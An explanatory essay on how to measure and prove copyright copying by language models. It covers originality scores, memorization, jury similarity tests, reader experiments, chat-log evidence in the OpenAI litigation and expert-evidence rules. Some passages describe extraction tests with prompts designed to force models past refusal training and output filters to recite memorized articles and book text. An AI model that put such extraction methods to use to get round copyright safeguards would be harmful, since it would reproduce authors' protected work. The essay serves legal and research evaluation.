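> originality of a work = average distance between the work and n samples that the model produces from a prompt

One measure of originality was tested on pictures of Mario and Winnie the Pooh. Mario scored as highly original when compared with pictures of "a mustachioed character". His score fell as the prompts added his red hat, blue overalls and white gloves, because the resulting pictures looked more like him.

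The Kafka story allows a rough test of the same idea on a plot, because Xu and colleagues had already drawn 100 samples. The second left is generic, appearing in 50 of them, the bakery is fairly common, appearing in 16, and the policeman's refusal appears in none. This ranking seems right, but a count of zero does not mean the model never writes a refusal, since an element that appears in 3 percent of its stories would be missing from 100 samples about one time in twenty.

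The result also depends on where the samples start. If the prompt already included the policeman's refusal to help, nearly every continuation would contain a refusal, and Kafka's twist would look generic. Choosing how much of the plot to include in the prompt requires the same judgment about levels of abstraction that courts find difficult.

Memorization causes a worse problem because it can make protected expression look generic. Chiba-Okabe and Su report that the phrase "Italian plumber" is strongly associated with Mario in the image model they used, so the most typical plumber it draws may be the protected character. They acknowledge that their estimate can fail in such cases. Likewise, if a model had memorized the scroll novel and put a sooty dog in 40 of 100 scenes, the estimate would classify the dog as generic. The more thoroughly the model had memorized the novel, the less protection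 the novel would appear to deserve. Haviv and colleagues, several of whom worked on the earlier proposal, accept that popularity alone does not end protection. An expression loses protection when it becomes standard, as an idiom does.

The remedy is to sample scenes from the same premise with a model that finished training before the novel came out. The scenes would show whether a model can produce details such as the dog without having seen the book. This should work for recent novels but not for *1984*, which came out before any capable model existed.

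### An author's manner

Output B could also resemble the novel in style. Stylometry identifies authors by habits that a program can count, such as how often they use common words like "of" and "but", how long their sentences are and how they punctuate. Authors tend to keep these habits when they change subject, but reliable counts need a lot of text. The scroll passage and output B both average about 15 words a sentence and output C averages 13, but a difference this small means nothing in passages of about 60 words.

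Suppose a user asks for a lighthouse scene in the novelist's manner and gets this:

> Agnes trimmed the lamp the way other women trim a child's fringe. By midnight the ship had gone aground, and the goat would not look at her.

The everyday comparison and the sulking animal are typical of the novelist, but the scene, characters and sentences are new, and the style isn't specific to any one work. Copyright doesn't protect such a style, because that would stop other writers from ending a disaster with a sulking animal.

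Imitation may infringe when it takes elements that belong to a particular work. A new adventure for Tommaso, his impatient brother and their inconsolable dog could infringe even with an original plot, if the novel had developed the characters enough. Courts have protected characters this way across different stories and formats. Chen and colleagues cite *Dr. Seuss v. ComicMix* (2020) to support the claim that copying an author's style can infringe, but the defendants in that case had also closely redrawn particular illustrations.

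Automatic style scores can't show where this line falls. Scharrenberg and Sun's automatic judge grades sentence structure and narrative voice as signs of infringement, so it might rate the lighthouse scene as very similar to the novel. EU law also has an exception for pastiche, which openly imitates another work's style, but pastiche was one of the two aspects the judge graded least accurately.

A successful imitation may contain copied text, which a style score alone would not reveal, so researchers have to check for it separately. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* looked for reused sentences in reviews that models wrote in the style of particular people. Gemini 3 Pro's reviews contained between 690 and 743 exact sentence matches, depending on the type of prompt, while GPT-5.2's contained two or three. *EDITORS Know Your Style!* (2026) also checks for copying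 in its tests of imitation, counting every copied string of at least 25 characters.

### Retelling a book from its reviews

Whatever a court would make of output B's eggs and dog, they don't show that the model trained on the novel. A reviewer might have written:

> In the best scene, Tommaso brings up a scroll in his hat as if it were a clutch of eggs. His brother can't wait until after supper and gets out the butter knife, and the dog sneezes soot for the rest of the night.

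A model trained on a few reviews like this one, but never on the novel, would have every event it needed to write output B. The Hubble models learned invented biographies from paraphrases in much the same way.

CopyBench can't exclude this explanation, because its event lists come from study guides. A model trained on the CliffsNotes for a novel, but not the novel itself, could match all 20 events. GPT-4 Turbo's results are consistent with such training. The model answered questions about the books better than any other model in the test and hardly ever recited them, yet it retold their plots in 3.4 percent of its stories. But it might also have memorized the books and been trained as an assistant not to recite them.

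Learning the scene from a review doesn't make output B lawful, because the novelist still invented the eggs and the dog. Even text openly presented as a summary can carry legal risk. In 2025, a US judge allowed a claim over ChatGPT's summary of a novel to go ahead.

A better test of whether a model was trained on the novel itself would use incidents too minor for anyone to have written about. A researcher could list events from the full text, search reviews, guides and fan pages for each one, and keep only those the search doesn't find. If none of these sources mentions the dog, output B's dog is hard to explain unless the model trained on the novel. The test would work best for books that few people have discussed. Fans of *Harry Potter* have recorded so much of it online that hardly any incident would qualify.

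## What human readers judge

A program can list the details that output B shares with the scroll novel, but in a US copyright trial a jury usually decides whether those details amount to infringement. To decide, the jurors compare the two texts as ordinary readers.

### The ordinary observer

*Judging Similarity* (Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014) traces the modern test for copyright infringement to *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), in which the songwriter Ira Arnstein accused Cole Porter of stealing his music. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, split the dispute into two questions. The first was whether Porter had copied at all, and experts could dissect the songs to help the jury answer it. The second was whether he had taken so much of what pleases lay listeners that the copying was unlawful. The court barred experts and dissection from the second question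 because it wanted an ordinary listener's reaction.

In a later dispute over two cookbooks about hiding healthy food in children's meals, the Second Circuit (2010) described this ordinary observer as someone who, unless looking for differences between two works, would tend to overlook them and find the works' appeal the same.

Most books mix protected expression with facts and conventions, so the court uses a "more discerning" observer, who sets the unprotected elements aside and compares the rest. The Second Circuit's *Nobile v. Watts* lists ideas and stock scenes among the unprotected elements. A more discerning reader of output B would do the filtration step mentally, ignoring the fragile scroll and concentrating on the eggs and the dog. A judge can also apply the test and end a case before trial. *DiTocco v. Riordan* (2012), a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes how authors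 who said the Percy Jackson books copied theirs lost this way.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, uses a two-part test, and a plaintiff has to pass both parts. The extrinsic test objectively compares the protected elements. The intrinsic test is based on an ordinary person's overall impression of the two works.

| Question | Who decides | Expert testimony |
|---|---|---|
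| Second Circuit: did the defendant copy? | Jury | Allowed |
| Second Circuit: would an ordinary observer find the works substantially similar? | Jury, unless the answer is clear enough for a judge | Traditionally not allowed |
| Ninth Circuit: extrinsic test | Judge before trial if the answer is clear, otherwise jury | Allowed |
| Ninth Circuit: intrinsic test | Jury | Not allowed |

In a trial without a jury, the judge answers all of these questions. Some courts relax the ordinary-observer rule when a work's audience is very different from the average juror.

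Jurors get little guidance on how to compare two works. When Balganesh and colleagues wrote, no federal appeals court offered model instructions for substantial similarity, and the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its own.

The intrinsic test may not last much longer. The photographer Jeffrey Sedlik sued the tattoo artist Kat Von D, who had traced his portrait of Miles Davis for a friend's tattoo. The jury found that the tattoo was not substantially similar to the photograph. In the Ninth Circuit's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), three judges let the verdict stand because they were reluctant to overturn a jury's intrinsic judgment, but two of them called the test flawed. One of their complaints, according to Morgan Lewis' *Judges Criticize Ninth Circuit's Copyright Infringement Test in Concurring Opinions* (2026), is that a defendant can often get an appeals court to review the extrinsic comparison,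 while a plaintiff who loses on the intrinsic test has almost no way to appeal.

In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out that opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of its judges. In September, Sedlik's lawyer urged them to abolish the intrinsic test, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*. *Major Change in Copyright Law?*, from the legal podcast Law Disrupted, describes a replacement in which the judge would decide which elements copyright protects before the jurors compare the works. The court does not seem to have ruled yet.

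### Facts that change what people see

By the time jurors compare two works, they have usually heard about the defendant's conduct and the plaintiff's effort. They are legally supposed to ignore this and compare only the works. Balganesh and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people can.

In the first, 152 people recruited online rated the similarity of eight pairs of images from 1 to 7. The researchers told everyone to consider only the works themselves. They told one group that the maker of each later image had not known about the earlier one, and the other group that the maker had copied it.

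The second experiment used one pair of photographs and a scale from 1 to 10. All participants knew that the later photograph was a copy and that a finding of substantial similarity could make the copier liable. This time the researchers varied how long the original photographer had worked on the shot.

| What people learned | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The later maker did not know the earlier image | 4.28 out of 7 |
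| The later maker copied the earlier image | 4.61 out of 7 |
| The original photograph took about ten minutes | 6.71 out of 10 |
| The original photograph took about two months | 7.21 out of 10 |

People in each comparison looked at the same images, so the difference came from the added fact or from chance. Chance would produce a gap as large as the first less than one time in 100, and a gap as large as the second about three times in 100. Among people told that the original had taken two months, 28.7 percent rated the photographs 9 or 10, compared with 20.1 percent of those told it had taken ten minutes. Other participants learned either that sales of the original had fallen by over 60 percent or that they had not changed, and this made no difference to their ratings.

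The effects are small and uneven. The two groups gave the *American Gothic* pair almost the same score, and only two of the eight pairs, both of rugs, showed a significant difference on their own. The result about effort is also weaker than it looks. The researchers saw early on that the sales figures had no effect, dropped that test, and assigned the remaining participants to the test of effort. Deciding how many people to test after seeing some of the results makes a chance finding more likely.

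Balganesh and colleagues accept that real jurors spend more time and hear far more evidence, which might weaken the influence of any single fact. They also suspect that a trial could have a stronger effect than their neutral wording did, because jurors may see a sympathetic author and a copier clearly motivated by profit.

In a trial over output B, the jurors might already know that the developer had downloaded the novel from a pirate site and that the novelist had worked on it for six years, though neither fact changes the text of output B. A shift of a third of a point would hardly matter for output A, which is obviously similar, or for output C, which isn't, but it could decide a close case like B.

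Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with prose. Experiments with music suggest that similar style could also mislead readers. In the *Music Copyright Project*, listeners who heard two songs performed in the same style, key and tempo rated the compositions as more alike than listeners who heard the same songs performed differently. Similarly, the author's manner could make readers of the lighthouse scene think it shared more of the novel's content than it did.

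### Experts who expect plagiarism

People can also miss copying because nobody told them to look for it. In an earlier study, experts judged AI-written research proposals to be more novel than those by human researchers. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told 13 experts in language technology to assume plagiarism and search for the source.

The experts examined 50 AI-written research documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of them for the study, and the other 14 were examples that two earlier teams had published to show what their systems could do. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (its method matches one or two existing papers point by point). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three papers. Gupta and Pruthi counted 4 and 5 as plagiarism and asked the source papers' authors to check those scores.

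The source authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents, or 24 percent. The figure was 36 percent including claims that Gupta and Pruthi could not check because they could not reach the source authors. One published example proposed a "resonance graph", which was an existing paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" under a new name. The experts who reviewed it for the earlier study were not looking for plagiarism and did not notice.

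Gupta and Pruthi also tested automatic detectors. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals and measured how many each detector caught.

| What the detector had | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and the paper it copied | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| The proposal and a search engine for papers | 68.5% | 51.3% |
| The proposal alone | 32.7% | 1.3% |

OpenScholar, an academic search system, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected no plagiarism in any of the 36 proposals that Gupta and Pruthi gave them. The models were fairly good at recognizing a disguised copy next to its source, but much worse at finding the source, which is necessary when nobody suspects a particular work. Every proposal was plagiarized, so the figures don't show how often a detector would wrongly flag an original one.

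People told to look for plagiarism can also see too much of it. In four cases the source authors lowered an expert's score by two points or more. The 24 percent figure includes these corrections, but the study had no comparison group of proposals written by humans. Human researchers borrow methods too, so the same experts might have found plagiarism in some of their proposals.

The study also can't show that the model remembered the papers. The system that wrote the 36 new proposals first searched for relevant papers and generated its ideas from them, so the source may have been in the model's input. The result doesn't show infringement either, because copyright does not protect a research method, even if taking one without credit is serious.

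### Liking a text and recognizing a style

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) studied judgments of quality and style in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. They hired 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, with 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain. In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

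Readers then compared a human imitation with a machine one, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written. In separate comparisons, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the imitation closer to its style. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college graduates. Together they made 10,920 judgments.

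| Share of choices that went to the AI text | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted models, quality | 27% | 57% |
| GPT-4o with further training, style | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-4o with further training, quality | 58% | 70% |

The paper reports its main results as odds ratios, which sound more dramatic than percentages. Its odds ratio of 8.16 for the experts' judgments of style, after the model was trained further, is the same result as 74 percent.

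The general readers hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement, they scored 0.10 for style and 0.08 for quality on the prompted models, while the experts scored 0.58 and 0.41. The ordinary observer in copyright law is more like the general readers than the experts. An average over hundreds of general readers can be stable even when individuals disagree, but a jury has at most twelve members, so its judgment may be less stable.

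None of these percentages measures copying. The lighthouse scene with the sulking goat would probably score well on style, though nothing in it is copied from the novel. Output B could score badly because it has little of the novelist's voice, even though its eggs and dog come from her book. A reader might prefer output C to both. Chakrabarty and colleagues offer their results as evidence on a different legal question, whether AI text could replace authors' books in the market.

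In a check for copied wording, the further-trained models' imitations had ROUGE-L scores between 0.16 and 0.23 against the original passages. These scores rule out long copied stretches but not retellings, since output B retells the scroll passage and scores only 0.25 against it. Readers also could not have identified memorized content by noticing shared events, because the instructions described what happens in the original, and a model could include those events without remembering them.

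### A protocol for comparing texts

These studies suggest how to design a reader test of copying that would stand up to criticism:

1. Two people who know the genre mark the facts, stock scenes and stock phrases in the novel's passage before they see any output, and record where they disagree.
2. Writers who have read neither the novel nor anything about it write scenes from the user's exact request. These scenes are the decoys. If the novel is recent, a model that finished training before it came out can write more of them.
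3. Each reader sees the novel's passage beside one other text, which may be a disputed output or a decoy. The researchers don't reveal who or what wrote it, whether anyone suspects copying, or how long the novelist worked.
4. The reader rates how similar the two texts are and then lists the details they share. Nobody asks which text is better or sounds more like the author.
5. At the end, the researchers ask whether the reader already knew the novel and exclude anyone who did.
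6. The researchers decide beforehand how many readers to recruit and what result would count. They report the ratings for every text and how far the readers agreed.

The decoys matter more than the instructions to ignore the historical facts. Readers may not be able to follow those instructions, since people in the image experiments could not fully ignore what they had heard, but decoys make this less of a problem. If everyone writes about a scroll that crumbles, the crumbling raises the score of every text, and a disputed output stands out only if it shares something more with the original. The writers that Chakrabarty and colleagues hired could not serve as decoy authors, because they had read 20 passages by the author and an account of the original scene.

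Suppose 19 decoys are ready and 30 readers judge each text. With outputs A, B and C, that takes 660 people, somewhat more than Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited. The decoys average 2.4 on a seven-point scale, and the highest gets 3.1. (All the ratings here are invented.)

Output C gets 2.3, the score a scene by someone who had never read the novel would get. Readers of Output C list Vesuvius and the ruined scroll, which the markers had already set aside as facts.

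Output A scores 6.3. Readers could easily see the resemblance without a protocol, but the test confirms that the historical setting doesn't explain it, because the decoys have the same setting.

Output B gets 4.2, higher than every decoy. If it were just another scene by an author without access, its chance of ranking above all 19 would be one in 20. The lists are more informative than the rating. Suppose many of output B's readers mention the cap that might hold eggs and the sooty dog, and none of the decoys contains either. The knife appears in three decoys, which suggests it is just the obvious tool. The markers disagreed about the knife, so the researchers report the results with and without it.

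The one-in-20 figure does not hold if someone chose output B because it resembled the novel. Suppose one independent scene in 500 would end with an unhappy dog by chance. A person who generates 1,000 scenes has about an 86 percent chance of getting at least one, and could bring only that scene to court. Choosing the decoys the same way corrects for this, by generating 1,000 scenes with a model that never saw the novel and keeping the closest. This requires a record of how many outputs the plaintiff looked at.

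Even a perfect result for output B would show only that coincidence is unlikely. Readers can't tell whether the dog came from the novel, a review or a search result. Finding that out requires evidence about the training data and the conversation.

The ratings also don't include a legal threshold. Output B's 4.2 shows that readers find it more similar than independent scenes, but a jury would still have to decide whether one borrowed scene is substantial in a novel with hundreds. Markers can also be wrong, because deciding that a dog is an invention and a knife is a convention is partly a legal judgment, and two markers can make the same mistake.

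Rules on expert evidence would also limit the protocol's use in court. A researcher could present the decoys as evidence that the model's details came from the novel, or use them in the Ninth Circuit's extrinsic comparison. But current rules exclude expert help at the intrinsic stage, where jurors decide by their own impression. Manta, one of the researchers behind the image experiments, has argued elsewhere that courts should use surveys of a work's intended audience to show infringement.

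## What chat logs show

Records of real conversations can show how often a model repeats protected text to ordinary users, unlike the evidence so far, which comes from prompts that researchers wrote or from outputs that somebody already suspected. The largest set of these records that outsiders have searched seems to be the one in *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. That litigation, before Judge Sidney Stein in New York, combines the *New York Times* suit with suits by other news publishers and by authors such as George R. R. Martin and John Grisham.

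In November 2025 Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the cases, ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with the users' identities removed. Experts for both sides searched them. In September 2026 the parties filed motions for summary judgment, which ask the court to decide without a trial. The motions were still undecided on October 23, 2026, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The figures below are the parties' claims, mostly from the defendants' briefs.

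### Two dozen matches

OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim passages from the publishers' articles in the 20 million conversations, or about one for every 830,000 conversations, according to OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). In a companion brief on the authors' claims, OpenAI (2026) reports 14 verbatim or near-verbatim passages from 212 books. The last row of the table comes from Microsoft (2026) and concerns Copilot, its chatbot built on OpenAI's models.

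| Who searched | For what | Matches | Conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | News articles | 24 | 20 million | 0.00012% |
| Experts for the *Times* and the Daily News papers | News articles | not given | not given | 0.00011% |
| Ziff Davis's expert | News articles | not given | not given | 0.00002% |
| Center for Investigative Reporting's expert | News articles | not given | not given | 0.000008% |
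| *The Intercept*'s expert | News articles | not given | not given | 0.000002% |
| OpenAI's expert | 212 books | 14 | 20 million | 0.00007% |
| The authors' side | Books | 31 | 108 million | 0.00003% |
| The authors' expert, in Copilot | 212 books | 24 | 8.2 million | 0.00029% |

The passages are short. The longest from news articles had 29 and 43 words. Of the 14 book passages, 12 had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. OpenAI says none made up more than 0.017 percent of a book. For the 122-word passage, that would require a book of at least about 700,000 words, more than twice the length of *A Game of Thrones*. Unless the passage came from an omnibus edition, one of the two figures must be wrong.

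Most of these passages are shorter than the roughly 37 words that researchers usually require to call a text extracted. A run of 29 words is still unlikely to match an article by accident, though it might be a politician's statement that many papers printed.

According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, the 212 books produced more than half as many matches as the publishers' over 10.8 million articles. The books' authors include some of the world's most widely read novelists, so the result fits the earlier finding that models memorize popular books best.

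### What a rate of 0.00012 percent means

A rate of 0.00012 percent is 1,200 cases per billion conversations. The publishers, quoted by MediaPost, say OpenAI has admitted to keeping "tens of billions" of conversations. At the same rate, 20 billion conversations would contain 24,000 cases. If the 20 million conversations are a random sample, the true rate could be between about 770 and 1,790 cases per billion because of sampling error alone.

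The choice of denominator affects the rate much more than chance does. The 20 million conversations contain about 95 million outputs, so the rate per output is about a fifth of the rate per conversation. The rate per relevant conversation is far higher. When it objected to handing over the logs, OpenAI (2025) told the court that the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99 percent of the conversations were unrelated to their claims about outputs, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones.

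| The same 24 cases, divided by | Rate |
|---|---|
| 95 million outputs | 0.000025% |
| 20 million conversations | 0.00012% |
| At most 2,000 related conversations | at least 1.2% |

The last row is rough because the concession came before the publishers had the logs. But of the three, it comes closest to measuring what a publisher might want to know: how often ChatGPT recites an article when the conversation is about the publisher's work. OpenAI's preferred rate mostly reflects how much people use ChatGPT for other things.

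The experts also did not all divide by the same number. *The Intercept*'s rate can't refer to the 20 million conversations, because 0.000002 percent of 20 million is less than half a conversation, but two cases in 108 million would fit. The rates also depend on how much text each expert looked for. The *Times* alone claims about six million articles, so it has far more chances of a match than a small publisher.

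Minimum match length has the same kind of effect, as the Copilot figures show. The 24 Copilot responses each shared at least 30 words with one of the authors' books, and the expert found no match for 202 of the 212 titles. For news content, Microsoft's figure is 59,545 Copilot logs with at least 16 words in common, or about 0.7 percent of 8.2 million. That count is about 2,500 times the one for books.

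Copilot's counts for news and novels are not directly comparable, so the 2,500-fold difference between them doesn't show how much more often it copies news. The news count uses a minimum match length about half as long, which lets in headlines and stock phrases from press releases. It also covers a far larger body of text, and Copilot can look up news articles while it answers. A fair comparison would count 30-word matches with news and exclude answers that drew on a search.

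### Search results in the count

ChatGPT has been able to search the web since early 2023. According to PPC Land, it turns the user's question into a query, sends it to Microsoft's search engine Bing, reads the returned snippets, requests the pages that look relevant and writes an answer from them. The answer can therefore quote an article that the model never memorized.

Where OpenAI reports the 24 cases, it doesn't specify whether they include answers written with search, or how many words a passage needed to count. If they include such answers, fewer than 24 cases are evidence of memorization. If they don't, the count leaves out articles that reached users through search. The length of a passage doesn't show whether it was memorized or came from search, because OpenAI limits how many words of any one source can appear in an answer that uses search, which would also produce short passages.

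Someone with full access to the logs could separate the causes fairly well:

1. Discard any passage that also appears in the user's own messages, since people paste in articles and ask for a summary.
2. Divide the remaining matches according to whether ChatGPT ran a search during the conversation.
3. Where it did, compare the passage with the text the search returned. If the words are there, retrieval is enough to explain the match, even if the model has also memorized the article.
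4. Where it didn't, check the article's date. A match with an article published after the model's training ended is a false positive, or a sign that the search records are incomplete.
5. Run the remaining prompts again, many times, on the same version of the model with search switched off. Passages that come back must be in the weights.

Outsiders would struggle with the second step. According to the publishers' motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026), OpenAI told them that it has no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs.

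PPC Land also reports a review of all 68 alleged regurgitations that the parties' opening expert reports identified in 108 million conversations. OpenAI's expert concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of the 68. The user may have asked for a particular article, or the answer may have linked to one, in which case retrieval is a likely explanation.

### Missing and altered conversations

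The publishers dispute the sample. In their July 2026 motion, they allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the *Times* sued in December 2023, including chats that users had deleted or held in a mode that keeps no history. They say OpenAI also destroyed nearly all logs from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. Wang ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve all output logs, but the publishers say it kept deleting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the demand for preservation inappropriate and a threat to users' privacy.

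Some of the deleted logs were among the 20 million that the parties had selected. The publishers say that OpenAI replaced over a million of these with other conversations, and another 731,402 because of a "processing error". They put the total at 10 percent of the 20 million, though the two figures add up to about 9 percent.

Replacing a tenth of the sample would matter only if the missing conversations were unusual. If all 24 cases came from the 18 million untouched conversations, and recited articles were ten times as common in the 2 million missing ones, the full sample would have had about 51 cases, which is still a tiny rate. The conversations that never had a chance of selection are a bigger worry. People who use a chatbot to get around a paywall may be more likely to delete their conversations, and nobody can now check whether they did.

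Redactions can also make recited text harder to find. OpenAI first delivered the sample in December 2025 with over 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation, and Wang called the data unusable. A second version in January 2026 had fewer, but the publishers say it still hid many names and web addresses. A redaction cuts a run of matching words in two, just as a changed word does. News reports are full of names, so if the experts searched the redacted text, they may have missed passages that ChatGPT had recited.

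The two sides also disagree about what OpenAI could have searched. In 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no efficient tool for searching its training data, and in 2025 it said that searching its output logs would require a custom system. The publishers say that an OpenAI witness contradicted both statements in April 2026. They say OpenAI had already built search tools for an internal project called Giraffe and compiled sets of 78 million and 10 million de-identified conversations.

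Those two collections and the 20 million add up to 108 million, which is probably where the larger denominator comes from. The publishers say the older collections contain no conversations that used web search. They also say OpenAI had assembled the larger one by June 2023, before it released the later models in the case, such as GPT-4o. Adding the older collections to the 20 million lowers the rate if later models or web search account for much of the copying.

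The publishers have asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to treat as established that the logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation and use of their articles in answers. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had mischaracterized events and were complaining about routine practice, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). The motion was still pending in September, and the publishers were holding back their output claims against OpenAI until the court decided it. If they win, the finding will be a penalty for lost evidence and will not show how often regurgitation actually occurs.

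### More in the model than in the logs

The logs record only what a finished product gave its users, and the model can produce more than that. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. It also checks outputs against a Bloom filter, a compact index for quickly checking whether a sequence of words is probably on a list. The list contains training passages that the models tended to reproduce in OpenAI's own tests. A low rate of copying in the logs could therefore mean that the model memorized little, that users rarely asked for articles, or that the safeguards worked.

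Both sides also ran tests that prompted the models directly. All the results come from the defendants' briefs.

| Test | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert, prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles | over 68,000 outputs | no regurgitation |
| OpenAI's expert, prompts designed to force out 19 articles | over 9,400 | 2.3% of the articles' text on average |
| Experts for the *Times*, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis | over 250 million | parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and under 4.4% of each on average |
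| The authors' expert, prompts with long passages from their books | 5.3 million | 30 matching words in fewer than 1% of attempts; longest run 1,899 words |

OpenAI and Microsoft treat these as extreme efforts that no ordinary user would make. That is a fair point about users, but it tells us little about what the weights contain. The small percentages also represent many articles. For the *Times*, 2.6 percent of six million articles would be about 157,000. The percentage may also be calculated over some articles that the models never saw. PPC Land reports that, by the publishers' experts' count, OpenAI used only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works in training. If the 2.6 percent refers to all 10.8 million, the share for works used in training could be as high as about 4.5 percent.

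The 1,899 words came from *A Game of Thrones*, a run too long to be a coincidence. GPT-4.1 reproduced none of the novel in tests by Ahmed and colleagues, but they supplied only its opening, and GPT-4.1 is not among the models in this case. The authors' expert, Shawn Shan, used prompts with hundreds of words from the books. As with any prefix test, success shows that the model stored the text, but not that readers are likely to receive it.

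In their motion, the plaintiff authors claim that the models reproduce their work for users (Class Plaintiffs, 2026), but the evidence is redacted in the public version, so the claim is hard to assess from outside.

### Copies without matching words

All the rates in the table depend on shared wording, so they can miss copies like Output A. It shares at most 11 consecutive words with the scroll novel, so both the 16-word and 30-word thresholds would miss it, although any reader would recognize the copy. A looser search for near-verbatim text, like the one OpenAI's expert used for books, might find Output A, but no search based on shared wording would find Output B.

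This gap matters more to the authors than to the publishers. According to OpenAI, the authors admit that ChatGPT doesn't give users complete copies or excerpts of their books, and object instead to its summaries and outlines. OpenAI responds that anyone can read similar summaries free online. A count of 14 matching passages can't settle that dispute, because a chapter-by-chapter retelling could appear in thousands of conversations without adding to the count.

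Counting retellings would be much harder. A program would have to compare events and characters, and its mistakes would matter a great deal if retellings were rare. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contained a close retelling of one of the books, and a detector found every one but also wrongly flagged one conversation in 1,000. In 20 million conversations it would flag 200 real cases and about 20,000 false ones, and people would have to read them all. Starting with the conversations that mention one of the books, its author or its main characters would take less work, but it would miss output B, whose user had never heard of the novel.

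## What courts and auditors can rely on

A detector that wrongly flags 20,000 conversations while finding 200 real retellings could still help a team with time to read everything it flags. But a US judge would probably not let an expert present its raw count of flagged conversations to a jury.

### What a judge asks of an expert

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side that calls an expert in a US federal court to show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions. The expert's knowledge must help the jury settle a disputed fact, the opinion must rest on enough data and on reliable methods, and the expert must have applied those methods reliably to the case.

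Judges decide whether a method is reliable mostly by the standard in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). In that case, the Supreme Court told trial judges to ask whether the method can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. These factors are guides, so a method can fail one and still reach the jury.

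The Court also required that testimony "fit" the disputed question. An astronomer's knowledge of the phases of the moon can help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark, but not whether someone behaved irrationally that night, unless science supports a link between the moon's phase and irrational behavior. Much of the evidence about language models likewise fits one question but not another. A prefix test that draws the scroll passage out of a model fits the question of whether the weights contain the passage. It doesn't fit the question of whether output B takes too much of the novel, because output B contains almost none of the passage's wording.

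Under these criteria, a judge could admit one finding from the disputed study that rebuilt novels from summaries and exclude another. An expert could testify about GPT-4o's 425-word run from *The Handmaid's Tale*, which passes any usual test of memorization. The judge could exclude the claim that the model covered 72.3 percent of the book, because that figure counts runs as short as five words, and Cooper's published critique is good evidence that the field doesn't accept that way of counting.

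Error rates are the hardest thing to supply, because a method with no false alarms so far may not have had many chances to raise one. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarm on n independent control texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean result one time in 20 is roughly:

> highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show that the false-alarm rate is below 1 percent per book, an expert needs about 300 control books without a false alarm. The extraction study on Llama used four books from 2025. Even if none of them raised a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 53 percent (calculated exactly, because the shortcut fails for numbers this small). A defence lawyer could use this to challenge the evidence. The best answer is that the new prose in one of the four, Emily Henry's novel, fell far below the threshold, so the next book is unlikely to cross it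 by accident.

Civil plaintiffs have to show only that their claim is more likely true than not, so a weak test can help them if they know its error rate. Researchers planted 100-token traps 1,000 times each in CroissantLLM's training data. With false alarms held to 1 percent, the test would catch about 8 percent of these traps, so a positive result is eight times as likely if the model trained on the trap than if it didn't. A juror who started at even odds would then put the probability of training at about 89 percent. Membership inference on an ordinary novel can't provide such a ratio, because nobody can measure the false-alarm rate for that novel.

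### The methods side by side

| Method | What a positive result proves | Error rate | Access needed | Hardest rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long run of shared words | The two texts have a common origin | Tiny at 50 tokens of ordinary prose, high for stock text | The output and the work | The words came from a quotation, the prompt or a web search |
| Completing passages from their openings | The weights contain those passages | At most 1 in 5,000 in one test of 50-token matches | Token probabilities, or many queries | The user never typed the opening |
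| Rebuilding a book from summaries | For long runs, memorization; for short ones, little | Unmeasured on unseen books | A model that outsiders can train further | The summary supplied the words |
| Training with and without the work | The work made the output more likely | Measurable by repeating the training | Training data and a great deal of computing | The retrained model isn't the one on sale |
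| Random planted code | The model trained on that page or a copy of it | Fixed by the draw, such as 1 in 1,000 | Token probabilities, and a code planted in time | Training on a page isn't copying it in an output |
| Membership inference | Grounds for suspicion | Unknown for a single work | Usually token probabilities | Unseen texts can score just as well |
| Matching plots and characters | The output shares events with the work | About a third of the events that one program reported were wrong | The output and the work | Stock plots, or a model that read the study guide |
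| Blinded readers with decoys | A resemblance beyond the shared premise | 1 in 20 with 19 decoys | Readers and independent scenes | Someone picked the output because it looked similar |
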